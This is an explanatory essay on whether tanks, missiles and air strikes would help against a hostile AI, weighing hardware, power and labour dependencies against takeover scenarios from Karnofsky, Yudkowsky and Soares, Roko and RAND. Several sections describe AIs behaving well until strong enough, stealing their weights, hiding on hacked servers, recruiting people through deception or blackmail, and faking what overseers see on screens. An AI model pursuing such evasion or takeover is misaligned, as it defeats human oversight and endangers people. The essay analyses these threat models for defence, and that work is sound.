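# Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter in a war against a hostile AI

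## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether conventional weapons would help much in a war against a hostile AI. Some hold that tanks, aircraft and shells would be nearly useless against an enemy that fights by hacking, copying itself and persuading people. Others reply that such an enemy would depend on data centers, chip factories and robot factories, which are the kinds of targets bombs and missiles are designed to destroy.

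A hostile AI is an AI system, or many copies of one acting together, that works to take power from people by force or deceit and that its makers no longer control. Whether one will ever exist is a separate question with a large literature, and we can discuss the weapons without settling it. Holden Karnofsky does so in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, leaves the reason for later, and considers how the fight would go.

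The premise also has to specify how capable the AI is, because every weapon fails by definition against an AI that is assumed to be powerful enough. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein confines the analysis to a wide middle range. Goldstein argues that systems much weaker than people would pose little risk, and that dramatically stronger ones would make strategic analysis pointless, much as nobody needs a theory of war to explain what happens when a person steps on an anthill. AIs with roughly human abilities fall between these extremes. They could mount cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological terrorism, but would still risk losing. The dispute over weapons is mostly about this range and its upper edge.

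Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal. On that definition, the enemy could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union or government of AIs that differ from one another. It might have no civilians, cities or territory, which Goldstein worries would make it hard for the two sides to agree on limits to the fighting. This would also affect the choice of weapons. Armies often win by threatening people and land that the other side wants to keep, but if the enemy had neither, only its equipment would be left to attack.

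### What an AI runs on

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that can be copied like any other file. The weights of some strong models are available to anyone. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model online for anyone to download and run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The chipmaker AMD (2026) measured the file for the previous version, Kimi K3, at about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours.

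Storing the weights takes very little hardware, but running them takes much more, because a running model has to keep its weights in fast memory attached to specialized chips. Kimi K3 contains 896 specialist blocks and uses only 16 of them for any one fragment of text, but different fragments use different blocks, so the whole set has to stay loaded. AMD tested the model on eight data-center chips with 288 gibibytes of memory each. The weights and the working notes for one very long text fill about 205 gibibytes on every chip. AMD wanted only to show that the model would start and answer correctly. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for efficient service. 问舟 (2026), writing on the Chinese technology site ITHome, points out that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is "downloadable" but far from "runnable at home", since even a heavily compressed version takes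 up about 1.4 terabytes.

A copy is one running instance of a model, and it needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. How many chips each copy needs depends on how many copies share one loaded set of weights. AMD's test settings allowed up to 64 requests at a time on the eight chips. At that rate, a million copies working in parallel would occupy about 125,000 chips. If each copy had eight chips to itself, they would occupy eight million. Neither number is a forecast, since speed, task length and later efficiency gains would all change it, but both show that running a million copies takes far more hardware than storing the model, which fits on a portable drive. Chips of this class each draw roughly a kilowatt, so even the smaller fleet would need more than a hundred megawatts, excluding cooling.

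Compute is the usual word for such chips and for the amount of calculation they can do. Because chips differ, analysts often add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Training a model, meaning the long calculation that produces its weights, takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates, using an earlier forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that if the first AI with human-level skills arrived around 2036, the compute that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on cost forecasts that could easily be wrong, but whatever the exact number, an AI that loses half its chips loses roughly half its working copies, even if all its stored files survive.

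The chips sit in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers with high-capacity power and data connections. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and chips switch themselves off when pumps and fans fail to remove it. Network links let copies of the AI in different buildings work together and reach the outside world. A data center cut off from the network could keep calculating, but its copies couldn't hack or talk to anybody.

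Data centers depend on an industry that builds and maintains them. In a January 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists what AIs would have to do for themselves if people were gone and AI hardware still resembled today's. To keep running, they would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips in a fab (a chip factory), and build new data centers and power sources for the chips.

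These dependencies differ in how quickly their loss would affect the AI. A copy stops as soon as it loses electricity, unless batteries or generators keep it running for a while, and it stops soon after losing cooling. If the AI loses its fab, the chips already in place keep working until they wear out, but it cannot replace its losses or expand. Anyone who treats "the hardware" as one thing will therefore tend to misjudge the effect of damaging either the power supply or the fab.

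People do most of this work now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and says that nobody has yet worked out the number properly. Lee adds that much of what these people know is not in any manual. He thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra answers that AI companies have good commercial reasons to train their systems on this knowledge, and that a quick enough learner could recover the rest by trial and error.

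### Weapons, by task

Conventional weapons are non-nuclear arms that destroy by blast, impact or fire. The term leaves out nuclear weapons, and it also leaves out hacking, radio jamming and simply turning off the power, though any real campaign would probably use some of these alongside bombs. It covers machines that do quite different jobs:

| Weapons | Task | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and infantry | Take ground and hold it | Wherever they can drive or walk |
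| Artillery (guns and rocket launchers) | Hit targets near friendly forces | Mostly tens of kilometers |
| Aircraft and long-range missiles | Hit distant fixed points | Hundreds to thousands of kilometers |
| Air defense (radars, guns, interceptor missiles) | Stop incoming aircraft, missiles and drones | From a few kilometers to hundreds |

Armed drones have no row of their own because they fit into several. A small drone does the same job as an artillery shell, and a large, long-range drone does the same job as a cheap, slow missile.

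The distinction matters because missiles may help where tanks would not, or the reverse. A tank cannot reach a data center on another continent unless an army first carries it there and fights its way in. A missile can reach the building in an hour or two, but it cannot occupy the site, search it or keep anyone from rebuilding it.

A precision strike is an attack with a weapon guided to a chosen point, usually from an aircraft, a ship or a long-range launcher. Planners call that point an aimpoint. A large site has several, so the number of weapons a campaign needs depends on the number of aimpoints rather than sites. The attacker must first know what to aim at, which may be the hard part against an enemy that hides behind stolen accounts and hired people. Working out who or what is behind an attack is called attribution.

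### Three stages of independence

How much a weapon could achieve also depends on how far the AI has freed itself from human hands.

At the hosted stage, the AI runs on sites that people control. A company owns the building, its employees hold the keys, and a utility sells the company electricity. The AI may be there openly as a product, or it may have rented the servers through a front company or broken into them. Whoever finds it can stop it by switching off the servers, getting a court order or calling the police. Military force becomes relevant only if those measures fail, or if the people in charge of the building refuse to cooperate.

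At the protected stage, the AI has a base that somebody or something would defend, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", or it has a government on its side. A switch or a court order from outside is no longer enough to stop it. The AI still needs people to staff its power plants, replace its broken parts and bring in chips that it cannot make.

At the self-sufficient stage, the AI's own machines can supply its power, repairs and new hardware without human labor. Cotra's test is whether the AIs could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. An AI that hasn't reached this stage could not kill everyone without eventually killing itself, which is a large part of why Cotra picked it as a milestone. Cotra thinks AIs might plausibly take over the world before then, and keep hold of it, while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

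These categories can overlap or be hard to tell apart. One AI could defend a base in one country while copies of it hid on rented servers in ten others. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. A count of the people an AI still needs would be more informative than a label, and Cotra would like someone to track it. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs something like the cooperation of a society, while one that needs a few thousand or a few hundred could get by on people it had threatened or won over. Lee accepts that an AI might direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered over mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces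 around the world.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

No public evidence shows that any AI has moved beyond the hosted stage. AI systems already do a good deal on their own over networks. Models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands and using software, whereas earlier chatbots only answered questions. The ranking of Kimi K3.1 Pro that 问舟 describes drew on more than 17,500 agent sessions with real users. But people still build, power and repair the hardware those agents run on.

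Factory statistics give an idea of how far machines are from taking over that work. According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. The total has more than doubled in seven years, the federation's president said in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026), and factories added over 600,000 in 2025. Yet the world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot to about 66 people. South Korea, the most automated country, has about one to nine. The federation uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes, which in practice usually means an arm. A machine can meet this definition without being able to move around a factory or find out why another machine has stopped.

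Humanoid robots, which might do that, are still rare. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's first count, which covers machines sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of these were not doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had fewer than 100 per plant.

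Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious obstacle, because robot hands fall well short of human ones and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. Lee also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialized robots with a person who does the last few percent of the job. Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack good enough AI, and that better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. So Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty.

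The 2025 figures cannot settle this, because the market may soon grow much larger. Bank of America's researchers, whom Reuters also cites, expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Their count may include machines that the federation leaves out, but the growth would still be very fast. Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest that self-sufficiency could come relatively soon after all.

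## The case that tanks, aircraft and shells would not fit the enemy

People who expect conventional weapons to do little against a hostile AI usually accept that a bomb can wreck a data center, but they doubt that anyone would use the bomb in time or know where to drop it. An AI that was vulnerable to air strikes would have good reason to delay the war until air strikes could no longer defeat it.

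Reduced to its premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Any hostile AI capable enough to worry about would know that people can switch off or destroy the computers it runs on.
2. It would therefore behave well in public while it copied itself, earned money and recruited people to act for it.
3. It would show its hostility only when it could survive the response, and perhaps never openly.
4. By then there would be no front line for tanks to hold and no complete list of buildings to bomb.

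### From borrowed servers to a headquarters

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes covers the middle of this chain in the most detail, without assuming superintelligence. The AIs in it have roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and their advantage is their number. Karnofsky gets "several hundred million copies" by supposing that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time, enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to fit more copies on the same chips.

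Karnofsky concedes that numbers alone would not protect the AIs. If everyone could see what the AIs were planning, people could strike or switch off the few places that house most of the machines, leaving far fewer AIs running. This is a large concession in an essay arguing that AI could defeat all of humanity, and he spends much of the appendix trying to get around it. On his account, the AIs would need an AI headquarters before anyone had cause to attack them.

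Karnofsky expects companies to create enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and to use them throughout the economy, possibly including in military drones and aircraft. In this scenario, the AIs wait at first. They mostly behave themselves, and although people occasionally catch one stealing or lying, the world does not give up on AI. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. There would probably be warning signs, but such a population can start fighting very quickly.

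Some of the AIs would look for property. They might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs would supply valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land. The site would officially belong to a person or a company, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong. The AIs might also stay where they are and exploit security holes in a company's servers, so that they all seem to be working for the company while using much of its computing capacity for their own plans. Or they might threaten a chief executive or a political leader, or make a deal with a government that would defend them.

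Once the AIs have a headquarters, they expand it. They buy more computers, build factories, and acquire enough weapons and allies that people hesitate to attack it, as Karnofsky says they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. The public might know that these AIs want autonomy and have done some unethical things, but still disagree about how dangerous they are. AIs elsewhere could join them when they attacked. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would then struggle to use their own servers and robots.

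In this sequence, an air force never has the means and a reason to strike at the same time. At first a strike would work, but nobody sees a need for one. Then the site looks like any other business. By the time the need is clear, an attack might bring retaliation.

Karnofsky offers all this as speculative illustration, but his claim that the AIs could keep a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, looks much weaker than the rest. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for AI, so on Karnofsky's own figures it could run ten copies at best. That is close to the eight per chip in AMD's test of Kimi K3. Three hundred million copies would then need some 30 million H100s. The chips alone would draw more than 20 gigawatts, about what twenty large nuclear reactors produce, and nobody could build that underground unnoticed.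 But a hundred thousand copies would need 10,000 chips and about seven megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center can supply.

The AIs therefore have to choose between being numerous and being hidden. If they outnumbered every army, most of them would have to run in the big, well-known sites where they started. A secret base would hold only about as many AIs as a big corporation has staff. Better software would let more of them fit, and Karnofsky expects the AIs to do massive amounts of research on improving it. But fitting all 300 million into such a base would take a 3,000-fold improvement.

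Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AIs, but he doesn't find it much safer. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who can rent enough computers can create a large number of AIs. A single escaped AI could hack enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and rent more servers. From outside, this might look like a group of people running a financial trading business. An AI that begins this way is small enough to hide at first, but it leaves behind more contracts, payments and electricity bills as it grows.

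### A narrow band for armies

A second argument, from an online debate about whether a chess player's skill can make up for missing pieces, is that armies matter only if people notice the danger during a short period between two extremes. If they notice while the AI is still in the laboratory, its developers can turn it off or never run it, so no army is needed. If they notice only when the AI is loose in the world and nothing short of military force could stop it, it has already had time to copy itself, disguise its intentions and gain powerful allies.

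This case assumes that the AI is clever. A person who was smarter than their opponents but had far fewer resources wouldn't start by declaring war. They would cooperate, make alliances, lie, run away and build up resources. Stories in which an AI openly fights the world's armies while still depending on human power stations usually work only if the AI misses something an ordinary person in its place would have seen. A useful test of such a story is whether it depends on a mistake of this kind. Chess is a misleading comparison because a player cannot put off the game for ten years or win over the referee.

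This argument works well against stories of a sudden robot uprising, but it assumes that the AI can choose when to act. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an essay in the same online literature, gives a reason it might not be able to. A hostile AI would want any successor to share its goals. To ensure this, it would have to secretly solve the problem of giving an AI reliable goals, which human researchers have not solved. If that proves too hard, its best option might be to flee at once, while it is still weak. It could therefore end up in the band where weapons count without having made a mistake.

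Escaping might also be harder for an AI than the argument suggests. One participant in the chess debate, writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, pointed out that such models had no access to their own weights, and that most employees of the companies that made them could not have smuggled the weights out either. Until an AI gets past those barriers, people have the advantage of physical control. The barriers do not exist for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download and run wherever there are enough chips.

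Switching off an AI that people catch early may not be simple either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. In *Un-unpluggability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor predicts that people will come to depend on AI so much, economically and emotionally, that shutting it off will be unthinkable, even if everyone agrees there is a 1 percent chance that the systems will help cause human extinction. If that is right, a dangerous AI could keep running at known locations for years. Weapons would work against it during that time, but few people would be willing to use them.

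*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the blog The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington for AI specialists and current and former officials, modeled on the scenario *AI 2027*. When the AI in the game openly rebelled, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost.

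The exercise is weak evidence. The game stopped there, so the result depended on the players' shared opinion of what the hidden AI could do next. A very capable AI would also barely fit on "a few computers" if it is anything like Kimi K3, which AMD ran on eight data-center chips. Unplugging everything had also disabled the other AIs that might have helped the players find it. The delay is more instructive, because the players needed months to get the shutdown done, while copying a model's weights or sending a missile takes hours.

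### Losing without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the stronger claim that humanity would lose, in the chapter *We'd Lose* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mainly have in mind an AI smarter than all of humanity together. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern military. Such an AI could draw on science that people have not discovered yet. It could also copy itself in minutes and think thousands of times faster than a person, since the switches in a chip work far faster than neurons fire.

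If the comparison is right, tanks and aircraft would be as obsolete as sabers, even if they could find something to shoot at. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think they need to name the weapon that would make tanks and aircraft obsolete. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their reasoning with the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human player, but nobody can predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome of a war with a superintelligence an "easy call" and the course of the war a "hard call". They add that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat us, because it could make many copies of itself that all worked toward one goal without rest.

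They do say how an AI without a body might begin to act. It could pay people or blackmail them with stolen secrets, then hack the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control robots. They support the first step with a real example. Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, asked its audience for money to rent a server, and by 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that people will give money to a chatbot, but Truth Terminal raised its money in public, so it is poor evidence that an AI could finance itself in secret.

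Several chapters of the book follow an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks along the way but blame human hackers, so any armed forces that responded would attack the wrong enemy. Identifying who is behind a cyberattack is known to be difficult, and officials and experts who rehearsed a rogue-AI cyberattack in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises came to see it as a key need.

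Kraus finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus also notes that better precautions might have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Companies could guard their weights more closely, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check other models' messages for signs of malice.

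Even critics of the book tend to accept its claim about the extreme case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is an unfriendly review, but it agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us if it could do anything any human has ever done, pursued long-term plans and did not specifically prefer that we live. Weapons would make little difference against an enemy defined like that. The cavalry comparison is harder to apply to the weaker AIs that Goldstein and Karnofsky discuss. A modern army would beat the cavalry of 1825 because it has factories, fuel and ammunition as well as knowledge. A modern officer who arrived in 1825 with only the knowledge would need years and a great deal of local help to threaten the cavalry.

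Much depends on how fast an AI could turn ideas into equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be fast, because the AI would learn what it could from simulations and existing data, then use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could greatly speed up development, but doubts that inventing self-copying microscopic factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Until the new equipment existed, the AI would depend on human-built chips and power plants.

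### Armies that never march

Some versions of the case involve no exotic inventions. In the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), LessWrong contributor Roko expects defeat to look more like Stuxnet than Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the Terminator films, and thinks it would be "downright boring". Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear site at Natanz while showing the technicians there false readings.

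Roko's scenario begins with an AI company that uses an AI adviser it doesn't understand. The adviser keeps giving the company advances, persuades it to keep the adviser secret, and covertly installs copies of itself in competitors' systems. It then encourages one laboratory to build useful robots and drones. Within a few years, all the rival powers depend on these machines for their economies and armed forces, perhaps because the AI has provoked a war that puts any country slow to automate at a disadvantage. Human experts still supervise everything, but the AI controls what appears on their screens. Roko thinks this could all take twenty years. By the end, the AI could kill people with drones, robots or a virus, and its choice of weapon would make little difference.

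Conventional weapons matter a great deal in this story, but the AI controls them. Unlike in Karnofsky's argument, the AI needs no hidden base, because its hardware can stand in plain view for two decades as long as everyone believes it belongs to humans.

The weak point is how much the AI would need from people in the meantime. Roko says the hard part of killing humanity is automating the economy, because an AI that killed everyone too soon would be left with an economy that no longer worked. That gives people years to change course. One reader replied that people could prevent this outcome by keeping real control of robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, or by having other AIs oppose the hostile one. Another suggested that the AI could deal with the army by leaving its old computing centers standing as decoys and building stronger ones in Antarctica and under crowded cities. The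 AI would still have to protect its computing centers from the army, and the new ones would need power stations, cables and a great deal of construction that somebody might notice.

Of these accounts, Ben Zweibelson's involves the least fighting. His article for Marine Corps University Press, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes what he calls a phantasmal war, in which an AI attacks people's shared sense of what is real. The AI might flood social media with convincing fakes, crash financial markets and disable public services all at once, and no one could trace the source. There would be no battles, and soldiers would never leave their barracks.

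Zweibelson accepts that some military targets would still call for "kinetic responses", the military term for physical force. He also says that today's AI cannot produce such a war. His article is theoretical and does not measure how much confusion would stop an army from functioning. Armies have backup communications and standing orders because they expect confusion, though none has faced it on this scale.

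### Why RAND left strikes out

The closest thing to an official study of the question hardly considers bombs. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a senior physical scientist at the think tank RAND, examined what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only options that could conceivably reach the whole globe and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. This left electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.

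In a footnote, Vermeer says he excluded physical strikes on power or computing infrastructure after an "initial, cursory examination" because they would be hard to scale up to global reach. Each missile hits one target, and many of the targets would be in other countries, whereas an internet shutdown would affect every connected machine. Vermeer also considers using explosives to sever internet hubs, but judges that there are probably too many hubs to destroy without international cooperation.

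Vermeer chose what to include in a short paper and lists strikes on key infrastructure among the subjects for future research, so the paper is not a RAND finding that strikes don't work. His scenario also starts late, with an AI that is already global or about to be and that might survive without human maintainers, which is close to the self-sufficient stage. For earlier stages, his remarks suggest local action. Where people can identify specific targets and don't need a worldwide effect, he would look for something less destructive than a nuclear pulse, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers.

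Vermeer also doubts the three options that he did study. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that it is best never to get into that position. He adds that planning with other countries beforehand would create more options, because each country could then act quickly on its own territory. A government that controls its territory can usually send an engineer to a data center instead of bombing it, so better planning would reduce the need for bombs.

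In an article about Vermeer's work, Vox pointed out that leading models already run in many data centers at once, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any servers it could reach before anyone shut it down. But the companies running today's copies know where they are, so an AI would gain much more from copies that nobody knew about.

### What the argument needs

For weapons to be as useless as this case suggests, the AI first has to spread unnoticed until it has built something worth defending. It has an advantage here, because only a few of its copies need to escape detection. But a surviving copy is dangerous only if it can grow again, which means renting, buying and plugging in machines while people are looking for it.

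It also needs enough hardware outside the known sites for whatever it is trying to do. Weights stored on a portable drive might allow a comeback, but they do nothing by themselves. A few thousand chips could support a great deal of hacking, fraud and persuasion, but not the hundreds of millions of workers that make Karnofsky's AIs a match for civilization. If strikes or shutdowns removed the large sites, people might face something more like a capable criminal organization than a rival species, at least for a while.

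Finally, the AI needs people. Until robots can do the work, someone has to sign the lease, repair the cooling system and replace failed chips. Cotra guessed that keeping today's AIs running would take tens of millions of workers. Most of them would not have to know who they were working for. The few who did know would have to stay loyal despite police investigations, offers of immunity and perhaps the prospect of an air strike on their workplace. Karnofsky lists ways to recruit such people but says little about keeping them loyal.

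A government would be a far more useful ally than any number of private helpers, because it could provide staff, electricity, air defenses and a threat of retaliation. An AI backed by a nuclear-armed state would not need to hide. Even if other countries knew where its data centers were, they would have to decide whether destroying them was worth a war with that state.

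## The case that an AI's hardware is an ordinary military target

The opposing case also starts from a claim few people dispute, that software cannot run without hardware. An army can destroy the building where a program runs. A large data center uses as much electricity as a town, gives off nearly all of it as heat, and cannot be moved on short warning. For over a century, air forces have attacked factories, refineries and power stations, which have the same weaknesses.

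On this view, a hostile AI would be easier to fight than many human enemies. Guerrillas can scatter among villages and keep fighting, but a large model would run extremely slowly if its chips were split among eight houses with ordinary internet connections.

### Power for chips and food for people

The simplest argument is that an AI needs electricity to exist and people do not. A human-level copy of an AI and a person use similar amounts of energy. On Karnofsky's figures, an H100 chip that draws 700 watts could run about ten such copies, at 70 watts each, and a human body uses roughly 100 watts, supplied by food. But food grows on every inhabited continent and keeps for months, and most people can survive a week without it. A chip needs power every second, through transformers and cables that somebody has to maintain. A base running a hundred thousand copies on seven megawatts would burn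 some 40,000 liters of diesel a day on generators, or about one road tanker's load.

Precision strikes have an advantage over the nuclear pulses and internet shutdown that Vermeer examined, because a missile can destroy one data center without cutting power to a nearby hospital. If every power grid failed for good, today's AIs would soon stop. Humanity would survive, as it did without grids until the 1880s, but the population then was about 1.5 billion. The eight billion people alive now depend on electric pumps, refrigeration and fertilizer plants, and a long blackout across a continent would kill a great many of them.

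An AI that depends on people also has a reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI with long-term goals must survive to pursue them, so it would be taking a risk by killing everyone before it could run its own supply chain. That would not restrain an AI that didn't care about surviving, and AI Impacts points out that some humans commit murder-suicide. It would also no longer restrain an AI that had become self-sufficient.

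### What a queen is worth

People could attack the AI's power supply, but a clever enough AI might foresee every attack. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal looked for a limit to what cleverness can do by playing against the chess engine Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed.

titotal is an amateur with a rating of about 1100 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. A master has about 2200, the best human player had 2853 at the time, and Stockfish 14 has about 3549. In the Elo system, a player who is *d* points weaker than an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a gap of 2,449 points, that comes to about one in 1.3 million, and titotal suspects that the true chance is much lower.

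Players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so a full side is worth 39 points without the king. titotal set Stockfish to full strength on the website Lichess, gave it about a second to calculate each move, and removed pieces only from its side:

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate | Rating needed to do as well without the handicap |
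|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| A queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. The method was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. At the start titotal had 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Trading off all the knights and bishops would make the count 27 against 18, raising titotal's advantage from 30 percent to 50 percent and leaving Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

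titotal did much worse when Stockfish played without a rook, losing about 20 games in a row before managing a draw and needing another 30 or so to win one. A rook is worth only a point less than two bishops, but it starts the game shut in a corner, so the two sides were practically equal during the opening. Stockfish usually won back most of the difference before titotal could bring the extra rook into play. Tanks on the wrong continent would similarly be of little use early in a war.

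titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answers that an amateur can beat a far superior opponent with the help of an extra queen. Miles's reasoning would also make it "obvious" that Stockfish wins without its queen, and it doesn't. If people discovered a rogue AI early, all the world's armies might face an enemy that still relied on humans for its electricity and servers. In that position, titotal writes, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" heading for your server farm at 800 km/h. titotal also suggests that a weaker AI under human control might beat a much cleverer one if it had enough resources behind it.

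titotal admits that the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen in a real war. Having 30 percent more people would certainly not be enough, since generals have beaten much larger armies. War also involves secrets, betrayal, new technology and many more possible moves, and titotal thinks all of these favor the more intelligent side. One reader added that strategy video games often give the computer large extra resources at the harder levels, and human players reliably beat it anyway.

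An advantage in material is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. No army has ever fought an AI, so nobody knows how well one would use its material advantage.

Newer chess programs have weakened titotal's result. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a losing position. Developers outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have trained versions of that program to play with missing pieces and exploit common human mistakes. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost to these versions 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it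 gave up a rook.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger test. The program gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, which left the human with 20 percent more material. Kaufman, who runs the program on home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. With three minutes a side for the whole game, Leela scored over 86 percent in some 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then allowed the humans an extra second per move. Even so, several days passed before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14.

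The amount of material needed to beat a more skillful side therefore depends on whether that side has learned what mistakes its opponents make. A hostile AI would probably have read most of what people have published about war. But even Leela loses if it gives up enough pieces. A reader who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess commented on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at many different handicaps. After several losses and a stalemate, the reader beat Leela when it had neither bishops nor knights. The reader attributed the win to the program having so few pieces, and therefore so few possible moves, that a person could check that each move was harmless. According to the analysis, its figures may also overstate Leela's strength, because people who win easily stop playing and because Leela's speed tempts opponents to hurry.

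More time also helped the human players. The Leela Chess Zero project expects its program's results to worsen noticeably with every extra minute its opponents have to think. If war is similar, people would have a better chance in a slow war against an AI that had already lost most of its means of acting than in a fast war against one with many options still open. Destroying the AI's hardware early would remove some of those options, but people could do this only if they already knew that a war had begun.

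### A robot industry in full view

A hostile AI could stop depending on people by building its own industry. The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers why so many stories of AI takeover rely on microscopic self-copying machines, which would work in secret, spread within weeks and need no human help. An ordinary robot industry would be visible and take much longer to build, so people would attack it before the AI could finish. Until the industry was finished, the AI would depend on a few data centers that people could bomb, sabotage or switch off.

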